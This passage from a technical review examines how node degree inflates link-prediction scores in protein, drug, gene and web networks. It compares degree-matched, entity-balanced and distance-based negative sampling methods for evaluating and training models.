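With σ = 1, the AUC is 0.84 when c = 1, 0.69 when c = 0.5 and 0.5 when c = 0. c can be 0 even when two networks have identical degree distributions, if their hubs are different nodes.

Co-authorship differs from the other two cases because the recording method did not change. Every preprint lists its authors, so Zietz and colleagues treat the network as a complete record without study bias. Their table gives the same 4,615 authors for both periods, and the full network has only 3 percent more edges than the one before 2018. The same people therefore remained hubs. The test apparently left out newcomers, who have no earlier degree to use.

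The failure on protein interactions does not show which network has the right hubs, because systematic experiments also produce errors and the two networks may record partly different kinds of relationship. Zietz and colleagues suggest that predictions based on biology may transfer better than those based on degree, but this test used only degree-based scores, so it cannot confirm that.

### How study bias can produce a power law

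Many biologists believe that degrees in protein networks follow a power law because of how these networks evolved. When a gene duplicates, both copies keep the original's partners, so proteins with many partners tend to gain more. Blumenthal and colleagues showed that biased and imperfect testing could produce the same pattern.

Researchers combined 41,862 studies into a human network of 471,693 interactions among 17,865 proteins. A power law was a plausible fit to its degrees, but the fit covered only proteins with at least 278 interactions, and the average protein has about 53. Among individual studies with at least 200 interactions, about 3.5 times as many failed the statistical test for a power law as passed it. But when the researchers merged 100 randomly chosen studies that had failed, the combined network passed in 53 percent of 1,000 trials. With 300 studies, it passed in 83 percent.

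Many of these experiments start with a chosen protein, the bait, and record which other proteins, the preys, bind to it. The number of times each protein had been used as bait also followed a power law and had a correlation of 0.57 with degree.

Blumenthal and colleagues proved that uneven use of baits and a small error rate are enough to produce a power law, even if no proteins interact and every recorded edge is an error.

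1. Let b(u) be the number of times protein u serves as bait. Each time, the experiment tests it against all of the roughly n other proteins, and each test gives a false positive with a small probability f.
2. As bait, u gains about f·n·b(u) false partners.
3. As prey in other proteins' experiments, it gains about f·n·b̄ more, where b̄ is the average number of bait uses per protein.
4. Its expected degree is therefore about f·n·(b(u) + b̄).

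For proteins that often serve as bait, the second term matters little, so their degrees follow the same power law as bait use. Blumenthal and colleagues simulated this case with real bait counts for 16,777 proteins. They set f to 1/1,700, so that the expected number of false edges matched the number of interactions in a real database. Each use as bait then added about ten false partners, and the resulting degrees followed a power law.

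If an evaluator hid some of these false edges, a degree-based score would recover them better than chance by predicting which proteins researchers choose as bait.

The proof also covers networks with a few real interactions placed at random. It assumes that every experiment tests the bait against all other proteins, which real experiments do not do.

Blumenthal and colleagues also simulated repeated testing on two kinds of true network, one with power-law degrees and one without hubs. When the false-positive rate was very low, the real data looked more like the results from the power-law networks. At rates above roughly 1 percent, both kinds were about equally likely to have produced the real data. The researchers compare this threshold with published error rates of 10 to 40 percent, but those are more plausibly the share of reported interactions that are wrong than the share of individual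 tests that give a false positive. If 10 percent of tests gave a false positive, a bait tested against 16,777 proteins would have about 1,700 false partners. It is therefore unclear whether real experiments exceed the threshold.

The study shows that the recorded degrees are weak evidence that the true network has hubs or a power law, but it does not prove that the network lacks them. Before correction, the 50 largest hubs included unusually many cancer-related proteins. The researchers tried three corrections: counting only a protein's interactions as prey, dividing its degree by its number of uses as bait, and using a single systematic study. All three made disease-related proteins less prominent, but they produced different sets of hubs. Chaperones were clearly prominent among the hubs only after the first correction. The researchers could not establish which correction, if any, recovers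 the true hubs.

### Correct but unspecific predictions

Even if recorded degrees were accurate, a model could still give nearly the same answer to every query. In genomics, this concern goes back to *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*. Guilt by association means predicting a gene's function from the genes it interacts with. Gillis and Pavlidis ranked all genes once, roughly by how many functions databases already listed for each, and used that ranking to predict the genes for every function, with a mean AUC of 0.90.

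This result is circular, because the list was built from the same functions it was used to predict. But the list also worked on separate data on disease-linked genes, with a mean AUC of 0.76 across 4,069 diseases. For Alzheimer's disease its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for GeneMANIA using protein interactions.

Degree can help predict gene function because genes with many listed functions tend to have many interactions. Ranking genes by their degree in a protein network gave a mean AUC of 0.63 across functions, compared with 0.70 for GeneMANIA using the full network. GeneMANIA's advantage was clearer near the top of the rankings, with a mean area under the precision–recall curve of 0.10, compared with 0.037 for the degree ranking.

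A higher AUC does not necessarily mean a more specific prediction. Gillis and Pavlidis compared the AUCs for two groups of genes with those from 1,000 random networks that preserved every gene's degree. The random networks almost never reached the first group's AUC of 0.67 (p < 0.001), but about 3.5 percent of them matched the second group's higher AUC of 0.78.

The opinion article *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis and Gillis, 2012) describes predictions for well-annotated genes as usually correct but generic. TNF, for example, is among the genes with the most functions. Predicting that it is involved in every process may often be right, but gives a biologist no reason to study it in one process rather than another.

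This criticism applies whether such genes really have more functions or have only been studied more. Gillis and Pavlidis therefore advise biologists to compare a program's ranking with the fixed list and to distrust the ranking if the two are similar. They do not recommend forcing all genes to have the same degree, because that would also destroy real information about how many partners each gene has.

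### Hub drugs in drug repurposing

Abo-Dahab, Hernandez and Arechiga Duran (2026), in *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs*, see reliance on network connections as a strength in drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, because the drugs of interest are already in the graph. Of their model's top 14 predictions of uses missing from the training data, they judged six to be established uses. One was dabigatran for pulmonary embolism, a use that US regulators approved in 2014, before the training data ended in 2022. Finding this missing record helps complete a database but is not evidence that the model can anticipate discoveries.

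Degree may not transfer even when a model is trained and used on the same drugs. Zietz and colleagues point out that known treatments are unlikely to be a random sample of all treatments that work. Abo-Dahab and colleagues moved 1,199 later drug–protein edges, about a quarter of the total, into the training data because the drug or protein had no earlier edges. Their test therefore excludes the cases where degree would help least.

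In *KG-bench*, Wei, Sasi and colleagues (2026) trained six graph neural networks on a 2021 biomedical graph with 996 known drug–disease pairs and tested them on pairs added later. They then checked one of the networks, TransformerConv, for bias and found that it recommended some well-connected drugs for more than 2,000 of the 9,336 diseases.

Wei and colleagues found no systematic bias against drugs without a known use in the training data. The median score was 0.394 for pairs with these drugs and 0.399 for pairs with the others. Among scores above 0.5, the medians were 0.649 and 0.647. The researchers conclude that the model captures biological patterns instead of overfitting to the drugs it was trained on.

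This conclusion does not follow, because a few hubs can dominate the recommendations without changing the median much. Suppose two groups of drugs have the same scores, except that 5 percent of one group are hubs that top the recommendations for every disease. These hubs raise their group's median only from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of the ordinary scores. The medians above 0.5 do not support the conclusion either, because they don't measure how many recommendations each drug receives.

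Wei and colleagues also cite the weak linear correlation (0.35) between a pair's score and how often its drug and disease appear in the training data. But recommendations depend on the order of the scores, so the rank correlation of 0.57 is more relevant.

Some of their other results point more directly to degree. Nodes in true test pairs had a mean degree of 61, compared with 13 to 17 for the random negatives, and the researchers attribute much of TransformerConv's ranking performance to this difference. When they removed all node features, one network, GCN, had an AUC of 0.83 and scores that correlated with degree at 0.69. Another, GAT, had an AUC of 0.25, far worse than guessing, and its scores correlated with degree at −0.46.

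One experiment does not fit this explanation. When Wei and colleagues shuffled the drug–disease edges in the training data while preserving every node's degree, all six networks fell to roughly chance level. A model that relied only on degree should have kept most of its performance. The networks may need the correct pairings to make use of degree, or the false pairings may have disrupted training. The AUC of the degree product on the same test pairs would show how much degree alone could contribute.

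Explaining a prediction does not settle whether it is specific to the disease. When the model suggested the drug anakinra for chronic bronchitis, Wei and colleagues examined 100 paths connecting the two, and all of them included IL1R1, the receptor that anakinra blocks. If IL1R1 is anakinra's only target in the graph, paths through the drug's targets would include it for any disease. In *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026) warn that an explanation can describe a model faithfully and still reflect hubs or heavily studied entities instead of a disease mechanism. They recommend checking predictions and explanations separately by node degree and data source.

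### When degree should count

Whether a prediction should use degree depends on whether the nodes have similar relative degrees in training and in use, and on whether the user needs an answer specific to the query. Zietz and colleagues propose two uses for the edge prior. If degree is wanted, the prior can serve as a starting probability that other evidence raises or lowers. If not, the prior can be used to adjust the scores.

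Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a hub gene a probability of 0.50 of being linked to a disease and an obscure gene a probability of 0.20. Their edge priors are 0.45 and 0.01. Dividing the model's odds by the prior odds gives about 1.2 for the hub gene and 25 for the obscure gene.

The hub is the better choice for forecasting which link the same database will record next, but the obscure gene is the better lead for a biologist looking for a gene specific to this disease. If the next links will instead come from a systematic experiment in which different genes are hubs, the probability of 0.50 is unreliable because it depends on a degree that does not carry over to that experiment.

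## Test sets in which degree no longer predicts the answer

If predictions need to be specific to the query, a model should not be able to score well on the test from degree alone. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing negative pairs whose nodes have about the same degrees as those in the positive pairs. Published procedures differ in how closely they match these degrees.

### Drawing nodes in proportion to their degree

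Aiyappa and colleagues keep the usual positive pairs and change only the sampling of negatives.

1. Make a list in which each node appears as many times as it has edges.
2. Draw two entries from the list at random.
3. Reject the pair if both entries are the same node or if the two nodes already have an edge.
4. Repeat until there are as many negatives as positives.

Node x appears k(x) times among the list's 2E entries, so each draw picks x with probability k(x)/2E, the same as for a random edge end. In the earlier example with 200 nodes, each draw picks a hub with probability 0.53, the same as for a node in a positive pair.

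Cappelletti, Rekerle and colleagues (2024), in *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance*, get the same probabilities without a list. They pick two edges at random and pair the source of the first with the destination of the second, trying again if that pair already has an edge. From a–b and c–d they get a–d, one of the two edges an edge swap would create. If both edges run from a drug to a protein, the new pair is also a drug and a protein. In an undirected graph, the program should choose at random which end of each edge counts as the source, because a data file may list the two ends alphabetically or in some other pattern.

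The degree product's mean AUC on the 90 graphs of Aiyappa and colleagues fell from 0.83 to 0.54 with degree-matched negatives. Zhang and Zhao found a similar drop on their eight networks. The drop was largest on the Wikipedia vote network, where the degree product's AUC fell from 0.93, the best of the simple scores, to 0.53. Resource allocation scored 0.69 on that network with matched negatives.

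The AUC of the degree product can stay slightly above 0.5 because the procedure rejects pairs that already have an edge, and many of these are pairs of hubs. In the 200-node example, about half of all hub pairs have an edge. Rejecting them reduces the share of hub pairs among the negatives from 0.28 to about 0.16, so the AUC is about 0.56. The effect is smaller in sparse graphs without large hubs.

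Degree can also be informative even when the degree product has an AUC near 0.5. Both procedures match the degrees of individual nodes, but they draw the two nodes in a pair independently. Suppose half of all edge ends belong to hubs and half to low-degree nodes, and that nodes tend to connect to their own kind. Of the positive pairs, 40 percent join two hubs, 40 percent join two low-degree nodes and 20 percent join one of each. With independent draws, the corresponding shares among the negatives are 25, 25 and 50 percent. The degree product then has an AUC of exactly 0.5, but a score that favors pairs of the same kind has an AUC of 0.65. A trained model could learn that score from the degrees alone.

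### Matching the target for each source

Matching whole pairs closes this gap, as Novák and colleagues did for their directed graph of websites on the Tor network. For each hidden link from site u to site v, they made a negative pair by keeping u as the source and replacing v with a site that u does not link to. They chose the site whose number of incoming links in the training graph was closest to v's. The positive and negative pairs therefore have the same source degree and nearly the same target degree.

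They compared this method with random negatives and with a directed version of degree-proportional sampling. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how well each one matched the degrees. This distance is the average amount by which the log degrees of one group would have to shift to reproduce those of the other.

| Negatives | AUC of the degree product | Distance, source out-degree | Distance, target in-degree |
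|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.976 | 3.15 | 0.95 |
| Degree-proportional | 0.665 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Same source, matched target | 0.550 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Degree-proportional sampling left a clear degree signal here, probably because the big directories already link to many popular sites. The sampler must reject those pairs, so the remaining negatives have lower degrees. Matching the target's degree leaves a smaller version of the same problem, since a directory that links to nearly every popular site has only less popular ones left as negatives. The "hard" negatives described earlier, chosen by topology or text without regard to degree, did not weaken the signal at all.

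Keeping the source also narrows what the test measures. In this graph, 95 percent of the links come from directories, so nearly every test question is about which sites a directory links to.

### Balancing every entity

Another approach counts how often each entity appears in positive and negative pairs. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, define the degree ratio of an entity v as

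r(v) = p(v) / (p(v) + n(v)),

where p(v) is the number of positive pairs that contain v and n(v) is the number of negative pairs that contain it.

Degree counts only an entity's edges, while the degree ratio also depends on its negatives. A virus that infects 45 of the 50 bacteria it is tested on has degree 45 and a degree ratio of 0.9. A virus that infects 100 of 500 has a higher degree but a ratio of only 0.2. With uniform negatives, however, entities of the same type get roughly equal numbers of negatives, so the ratio ranks them in nearly the same order as degree does.

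A test set with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative pairs can still have this bias if some drugs appear only in positive pairs and others only in negative ones. In an entity-balanced set, each drug and each protein appears in about as many positive pairs as negative ones. Ahmadian and colleagues build such sets in two stages.

1. Start with all positive pairs and add negatives one at a time. The weight of a candidate is the sum, over its entities, of their current positive count minus their current negative count. The program draws a candidate with probability proportional to its weight and then updates the counts. For example, a drug with 10 positives and 2 negatives and a protein with 5 positives and 4 negatives give their pair a weight of 8 + 1 = 9.
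2. Improve the set by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and accepts some harmful ones, though fewer as it proceeds. Each change adds or removes one positive and one negative. The search tries to maximize H + γ·(number of pairs), where H measures balance and γ controls how much it favors a larger set.

An entity's balance is the entropy of its degree ratio r, −r·log₂ r − (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r). This is 1 at a ratio of 0.5, 0.47 at a ratio of 0.9, and 0 when all its pairs have the same label. H averages these values within each type of entity, giving more weight to entities with more positives, and then averages across types. The evaluator repeats the procedure to get several test sets and reports the mean result.

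If the balance is exact, any score that depends on only one of the two entities has an AUC of 0.5, because each entity makes up the same share of the positives and the negatives. But the earlier example of hubs and minor nodes could be entity-balanced, so a score that uses both degrees may still do better than guessing.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested this on drug–target prediction with a baseline that scores each drug–protein pair using only the protein's degree ratio. Under ordinary evaluation, it performed about as well as advanced trained models. In entity-balanced tests, baselines that use only degree ratios fell close to random guessing. The deep-learning model MIDTI also dropped sharply and did little better than these baselines. The degree-ratio baselines had done well on ROC curves, precision–recall curves and hits@k, so these metrics had not revealed the problem.

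The drug–target data contained no confirmed negatives, so the researchers treated every unrecorded pair as negative. But they found the same shortcut in five virus–host datasets whose negatives came from experiments, so real negatives are not enough to prevent it. The fall was smaller for drug synergy, where the task is to predict whether two drugs work especially well together on a given cell line, because the entities in that dataset were already more balanced.

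An older solution is to test only on entities that never occur in the training data. Ahmadian and colleagues object that graph-based methods need an entity's training edges to make predictions about it. When each example involves three entities, separating all three between the training and test sets also discards much of the data. A model may even estimate a new protein's degree ratio from proteins with similar sequences. Entity balancing avoids these problems because the same entities can appear in training and testing.

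### Lower scores and changed rankings

Cappelletti and colleagues measured how much the choice of negatives changes the apparent accuracy of node embeddings. One of their tasks was to predict synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives losing either of two genes but dies if it loses both. Their graph has 2,445 such gene pairs. The 20 genes with the most pairs have 106 each on average, compared with 2.8 for all genes, and 85 percent of the pairs include at least one of these 20.

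They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random classification and 1 for perfect classification. If there are as many positives as negatives and the classifier makes the same number of errors on each, MCC is 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy.

Walklets, a random-walk embedding, had an MCC of 0.49 with uniform negatives and 0.26 with degree-matched ones, equivalent to accuracies of 74.5 and 63 percent. Its MCC for predicting which proteins a drug acts on fell from 0.90 to 0.17, equivalent to 95 and 58.5 percent. Five other embedding methods also scored lower on the drug–protein task with matched negatives. HOPE, which builds its vectors from counts of common neighbors, showed no substantial difference between the two kinds of negatives on synthetic lethality. Unlike AUC, MCC depends on the classifier's cut-off, so these drops may be partly due to a poorly placed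 cut-off.

Matched negatives can also change which method looks best. In the dark-web study, the degree product went from first place among these four scores to last:

| Score | Random negatives | Same source, matched target |
|---|---|---|
| Degree product | 0.978 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression on graph features | 0.969 | 0.625 |
| Logistic regression on graph and text features | 0.967 | 0.672 |
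| Logistic regression on page text | 0.961 | 0.633 |

Common neighbors, Jaccard and Adamic–Adar scored between 0.53 and 0.55 in the matched test. Two graph autoencoders did best, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.91. These graph neural networks encode nodes as vectors and reconstruct edges from the vectors. Leftover degree information cannot explain their scores, since a control that used the incoming and outgoing degrees of both sites reached only 0.574.

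The autoencoders scored well without structural rules. One given only page content scored 0.907, compared with 0.769 for one given only structural features, and versions without message passing scored about 0.90. A high score in a degree-matched test is therefore evidence that a model uses information beyond degree, but that information may come from the nodes' features instead of the graph.

Zhang and Zhao found that an apparent improvement reversed. They studied methods that add a centrality score, which measures a node's overall importance in the network, to a simple score S such as common neighbors. Their main version used DomiRank, a centrality score based on a model of competition between neighboring nodes. If C(x) is the centrality of node x, the combined score is

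- S(x,y)·(1 + 5·C(x)·C(y)) if x and y have a common neighbor, and
- 0.1·C(x)·C(y) if they do not.

For the degree product, the first formula applies to every pair. The second formula ranks pairs that would otherwise tie at zero. Zhang and Zhao compared the combined scores with the original ones on eight networks, using five splits of each. They kept the splits, positives and scoring formulas the same and changed only the negatives.

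| Original score | Mean change in AUC, all unconnected pairs | Splits improved | Mean change in AUC, degree-matched negatives | Splits improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbors | +0.0077 | 29 of 40 | −0.0100 | 5 of 40 |
| Adamic–Adar | +0.0047 | 29 of 40 | −0.0117 | 1 of 40 |
| Resource allocation | +0.0042 | 29 of 40 | −0.0114 | 1 of 40 |
| Jaccard | +0.0091 | 34 of 40 | −0.0069 | 11 of 40 |
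| Degree product | +0.0011 | 28 of 40 | +0.0006 | 22 of 40 |

With matched negatives, adding centrality made resource allocation worse on all eight networks. The conclusions were the same whether the list of nodes used degrees from the full graph or the training graph, and with either one or ten negatives per positive.

DomiRank correlates with degree, at 0.34 to 0.62 across networks, so part of what it adds is degree. This part helps in the standard test but adds noise in the matched test, where it varies from pair to pair without indicating which pairs are real. Clustering may also contribute to the reversal. In a clustered network, connected hubs nearly always have common neighbors, while unconnected hubs are more likely to have none. Among pairs without common neighbors, the negatives may therefore have higher degrees than the positives, and the second line would rank them in the wrong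 order.

### Agreement with recommendation rankings

In a recommendation task, a method ranks possible partners for one node at a time, and only the top of the list matters. Aiyappa and colleagues report that the degree-corrected test reflects performance on this task better than the standard test does. This is useful evidence for the degree-corrected test because recommendation is closer to how people use link prediction.

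Some agreement between the degree-matched test and a recommendation task is expected. Recommendation ranks candidate partners for a single node, whose degree is the same for every candidate and so cannot affect the order. In the standard test, the degrees of both nodes affect the score. But a candidate's own degree still matters in recommendation, whereas matching removes its effect. The right answers in a recommendation task are usually hidden edges from the same graph, so agreement between the two tests does not show that either predicts success at finding unrecorded edges.

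By Zhang and Zhao's counts of correct pairs at the top of the ranking, plain resource allocation beat the version with centrality on seven of the eight networks. Plain resource allocation also has the higher degree-matched AUC on those seven networks, while the standard AUC agrees with the counts on only three. However, some of the differences are tiny, and the counts come from a single ranking of all pairs rather than separate recommendations for each node.

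The dark-web study is a counterexample. For each hidden link, Novák and colleagues ranked the true target against every site that the source was not already known to link to.

| Method | AUC, matched negatives | Mean reciprocal rank | hits@10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational graph autoencoder | 0.906 | 0.214 | 0.53 | 9.7 |
| Graph autoencoder | 0.899 | 0.201 | 0.50 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression, graph and text | 0.672 | 0.081 | 0.22 | 30.0 |
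| Degree product | 0.550 | 0.165 | 0.37 | 16.3 |

The two autoencoders lead in both tests. The degree product does better than logistic regression at ranking but worse in the matched test. The standard AUC, like the ranking test, places the degree product ahead of logistic regression. The degree product probably ranks better because the full list contains many obscure sites, which it places near the bottom. Logistic regression was trained on matched negatives, so it had little chance to learn to do the same.

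The ranking result also depends on how the evaluator weights queries. In the figures above, a directory with many hidden links counts more than one with few. When every directory counts equally, the two autoencoders have mean reciprocal ranks of 0.145 and 0.152, compared with 0.147 for the degree product. They lose almost all of their lead over degree, even though their AUCs in the matched test are about 0.90.

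### Real edges among the negatives

Degree matching may select more pairs that are really connected but have no recorded edge than uniform sampling does. If missing edges resemble recorded ones, they too are more common between hubs. In the log-normal model, a degree-matched negative is then e^(2σ²) times as likely as a uniformly sampled one to be a missing edge. The factor is about 7 for σ = 1 and 90 for σ = 1.5.

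The graph's sparsity determines whether this matters. In the protein network that Cappelletti and colleagues used, 0.18 percent of pairs have a recorded edge. If as many real edges are missing as are recorded, about 0.18 percent of uniform negatives are real edges. Among matched negatives, the share is about 1.3 percent for σ = 1 and 16 percent for σ = 1.5.

If a share q of the negatives are real edges that score like the positives, a method with a true AUC of A has a measured AUC of

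(1 − q)·A + q/2.

An AUC of 0.90 then becomes 0.895 when q is 1.3 percent and about 0.84 when q is 16 percent. The error can be large in very unequal graphs, and it makes comparisons between graphs unreliable. It doesn't change the ranking of methods in the same test, because a higher A always gives a higher measured value. Cappelletti and colleagues warn that negatives too similar to the positives can make a method look worse than it is.

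False negatives can also harm training. *RNA knowledge-graph analysis through homogeneous embedding methods* (2025) compared two methods of sampling training and test edges. One produced 21 percent false negatives in predicting links between microRNAs and diseases, and 23 percent for links between microRNAs and phenotypes. Accuracy on the real edges was 50 percent with that method and more than 75 percent with the other.

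The problem is smaller if missing edges are mostly between low-degree nodes, as some of the earlier evidence suggests. Using experimentally confirmed negatives avoids the problem, but few datasets have enough of them.

### Differences from practical use

A second objection is that nobody uses a link predictor on degree-matched pairs. Someone searching all unconnected pairs of proteins will mostly see low-degree pairs and needs a method that can reject them. A matched test leaves out most of these easy cases, so its AUC does not estimate performance in such a search.

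Cappelletti and colleagues reply that biologists often look for new partners of genes that are already well connected. The candidates in such a search are more like matched negatives than uniform ones, so the matched test gives the more realistic estimate. This argument holds for searches around known hubs, but not for surveys of the whole network or searches for partners of little-studied genes.

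The usual test may also differ from practical use. *Link prediction accuracy on real-world networks under non-uniform missing-edge patterns* (2024) points out that researchers commonly assume edges go missing uniformly at random, although the real pattern is likely to be uneven because of the system itself or how people sampled it. Correcting the negatives does not help with this, because the positives are still a random sample of recorded edges.

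Yilmaz, Yorgancioglu and Koyuturk (2025), in *Bias-aware training and evaluation of link prediction algorithms in network biology*, found that testing on edges recorded later still favors "rich" nodes, meaning those with high degree. One likely reason is that researchers keep studying the same proteins. Yilmaz and colleagues call for training and evaluation that take this bias into account.

### When degree has a real effect

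Degree matching also prevents a model from scoring better by learning real differences in how readily nodes connect. Ahmadian and colleagues give the example of proteins that bind strongly to many partners. A model that correctly learns this gets no credit for it in an entity-balanced test.

It may even lose points. Take the earlier model that combines two independent clues, degree and closed triangles, each with an AUC of 0.80 by itself. The best combination scores 0.88 in the standard test. In a matched test, the degree clue becomes noise, and the combined model's AUC falls to

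Φ(b² / √(a² + b²)) = 0.72,

where a and b, both 0.84 here, are the strengths of the degree and triangle clues. A model that uses only triangles scores 0.80 in both tests. The matched test therefore ranks it above the combined model, although both contain the same information about triangles. A drop in a matched test can mean that a model relies on degree, but it does not mean that the model has learned nothing else.

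If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, an evaluator could divide the model's odds by the odds from the edge prior before running the matched test. In this example, the division would remove the degree clue and restore the combined model's AUC to 0.80. This correction works less well for models whose scores are not probabilities.

Ahmadian and colleagues recommend using entity-balanced evaluation alongside conventional evaluation, and Cappelletti and colleagues advise reporting results with both uniform and degree-matched negatives. Conventional results include the benefit of degree, which is relevant if the same nodes will be hubs when the model is used. But the hubs may differ. For example, a virus that infects most of the bacteria in one collection may infect few in another.

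Even when degree ratios carry over, the balanced test can reveal errors that are hard to see in the conventional one. Suppose a protein has very few known drugs. A model that relies on the degree ratio will reject every drug for it, which is nearly always correct but misses the few drugs that bind. In an entity-balanced test, half of that protein's pairs are positive, so the same model would be wrong on half of them.

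## Training models that do not rely on degree

A degree-matched test can reveal that a model relies on degree, but it does not reduce that reliance. Researchers have tried to do so by changing the pairs a model trains on, the objective it optimizes, the scores it produces, or the graph data.

Removing degree usually lowers a model's score on the ordinary test, where using degree raises the score. In the earlier example of two independent clues, degree and triangles, dropping degree lowers the ordinary AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. If a method for removing degree does not lower the ordinary score, the model has either found other information to replace degree or still uses it.

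### Degree-matched negatives in training

As shown earlier, training with uniform negatives teaches a model to include the term ln[k(x)·k(y)/⟨k⟩²] in its score. With degree-matched negatives, node pairs with a higher degree product appear more often among both positives and negatives, so the term cancels. The remaining score measures how much more often two nodes connect than their degrees predict.

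Suppose a graph has ten equal communities, and half of every node's edges stay inside its own community. Same-community pairs are 5 times as common among the edges as expected from degree alone, and different-community pairs are 0.56 times as common. With matched negatives, the best score ranks every same-community pair above every different-community pair. With uniform negatives, a different-community pair outranks a same-community pair whenever its degree product is more than nine times as large. If degrees are log-normal with σ = 1, this happens in about 14 percent of comparisons between a random pair of each kind.

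Aiyappa and colleagues tested degree-matched training on synthetic graphs with planted communities. They report that it reduced overfitting to node degree and helped models learn relevant structure. Community detection is a useful check because it does not involve negative pairs, so a model cannot do well merely by adapting to how a test samples them. But planted communities are a favorable case, since a node's degree is only weakly related to its community. Degree and structure may be harder to separate in a real graph.

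Because the sampler draws the two nodes independently, a model can still learn that hubs tend to connect to other hubs.

The dark-web study suggests how much ranking performance a model can lose when it is trained on matched negatives. When each hidden link competed with all other sites, the logistic regression that Novák and colleagues trained this way had only half the mean reciprocal rank of the degree product.

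### A new balanced set in every epoch

UnbiasNet, a training method by Ahmadian and colleagues, uses their entity-balanced sampler to build training sets as well as test sets. It works with any neural network trained in epochs (passes through the training data).

1. Run the sampler several times with different random seeds to get several balanced sets.
2. Train on the first set in the first epoch, on the second set in the next, and so on.
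3. After the last set, start again with the first.

A single balanced set would leave most of the negatives unused. If a dataset has 2,000 positive pairs among a million possible ones, a balanced set contains at most about 2,000 negatives, or 0.2 percent of those available. A hundred different sets could together cover up to 20 percent.

In an ablation, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, and the results support this reasoning. Training on one balanced set gave the model too little variety and lowered its score on the ordinary test. Training on many sets without entity balance improved results only marginally. Combining many sets with entity balance improved results on both tests.

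For drug–target prediction, UnbiasNet had the highest AUC of the models tested on entity-balanced sets and remained competitive on the ordinary test. Ahmadian and colleagues also built a series of test sets ranging from very unbalanced to nearly balanced. The other models' scores fell steadily as the sets became more balanced, while UnbiasNet's hardly changed. Results were similar for drug synergy.

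However, the same sampler produced UnbiasNet's training sets and the balanced test sets. Part of UnbiasNet's lead may therefore come from training on data that resembled the test data, unlike the other models.

An analysis of the features each model used provides evidence that does not depend on the sampler. The models predicted which viruses infect which strains of *Escherichia coli* from the protein families in each genome. A conventionally trained network relied mostly on viral protein families that few viruses have. Such a family nearly identifies the virus, so the network can use it to recall how many strains that virus infects. UnbiasNet drew more evenly on viral and bacterial features. The bacterial features it used more often concerned the cell wall, surface sugars and flagella, to which many viruses attach. A model would need this kind of information to predict specific infections.

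Smaller sets are easier to balance, so this method involves a tradeoff between balance and size. Ahmadian and colleagues trained three versions with different settings and found that less balance and less data each made results on the balanced test slightly worse.

### Negatives from distant pairs

Another approach is to take negative examples from parts of the graph where an unrecorded edge is unlikely. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) applied it to ligands, small molecules such as drugs that may bind to a protein, in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*.

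Researchers first examined DeepPurpose, a deep-learning model that takes a ligand's chemical formula and a protein's amino-acid sequence as input. In its training data, 92 percent of ligands and 52 percent of proteins had only positive or only negative examples. A model given only the number of positive and negative examples for each node matched DeepPurpose's AUC of 0.86. When the researchers shuffled the formulas and sequences among the nodes and retrained DeepPurpose, its AUC was still 0.84. DeepPurpose had apparently used the formulas and sequences mainly to identify nodes.

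AI-Bind tries to give every node both positive and negative examples. Its training negatives are protein–ligand pairs seven steps apart in the graph of known bindings. Laboratory measurements support this choice, since binding weakens on average as distance grows, and beyond seven steps the average falls below the usual threshold for binding. The researchers also removed every node that still had only positive or only negative examples. They tested the model on pairs at least 11 steps apart and pairs that experiments had shown not to bind.

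These negatives did not remove the degree signal. On new pairs of known proteins and known ligands, the count-based model still performed about as well as the trained models. But when both the protein and the ligand were new, no counts were available, and the count-based model had an AUC of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose and 0.75 for the best version of AI-Bind.

AI-Bind's lead over DeepPurpose is not due to the negatives alone, because its vectors for ligands and proteins came from separate training on 19.9 million compounds and about 547,000 proteins. The closest comparison for the effect of the negatives is between DeepPurpose's own scores on new nodes, which were 0.61 with the original data and 0.65 with the new negatives. But the test pairs changed too, and the 0.61 score varied by about 0.07 between runs.

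The researchers also compared AI-Bind's predictions with docking simulations, which estimate how strongly a molecule binds from its three-dimensional fit. For proteins related to COVID-19, the predicted probabilities had a rank correlation of −0.51 with binding energy, where lower energy means stronger binding. This check uses no negatives from the graph. The correlation is more informative than the fact that 74 of the top 84 predictions passed a lenient threshold, because at least half of the bottom predictions passed it too.

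### Negatives from unlikely pairs

In *Topology-driven negative sampling enhances generalizability in protein–protein interaction prediction*, Chatterjee, Ravandi and colleagues (2025) chose negatives by degree, but did the opposite of degree matching.

1. They calculated the probability of an edge between every two of about 18,000 human proteins from the degrees alone.
2. They kept the 10 million least likely of roughly 156 million pairs.
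3. They discarded pairs with a path of three edges between them, because interacting proteins tend to have many such paths. About 3.06 million negatives remained.

Using the least likely pairs as negatives makes degree more predictive than sampling negatives uniformly, because the least likely pairs are those with the lowest degrees. In the log-normal model with σ = 1, only 0.2 percent of positive pairs have a degree product as low as those of the 10 million least likely pairs. If those 10 million pairs were the negatives, the degree product would separate them from the positives with an AUC above 0.99.

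The test partly guards against this, because none of its proteins appeared in training and the model, UPNA-PPI, received only amino-acid sequences. But a sequence can indicate a protein's likely degree. Humans have more than 400 olfactory receptors, which detect smells, and about 15,000 of the negative pairs included one. A model that recognizes this family can reject those pairs without considering the other protein.

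UPNA-PPI had an AUC of 0.79 when trained on the new negatives, compared with 0.74 when trained on random ones. The area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.67 to 0.87. Both versions were tested on the same data, which included negatives from the new procedure as well as experimental ones, so the version trained on the new negatives had already seen examples like some of those in the test. The comparison also does not show how much worse that version does on a test with uniform negatives.

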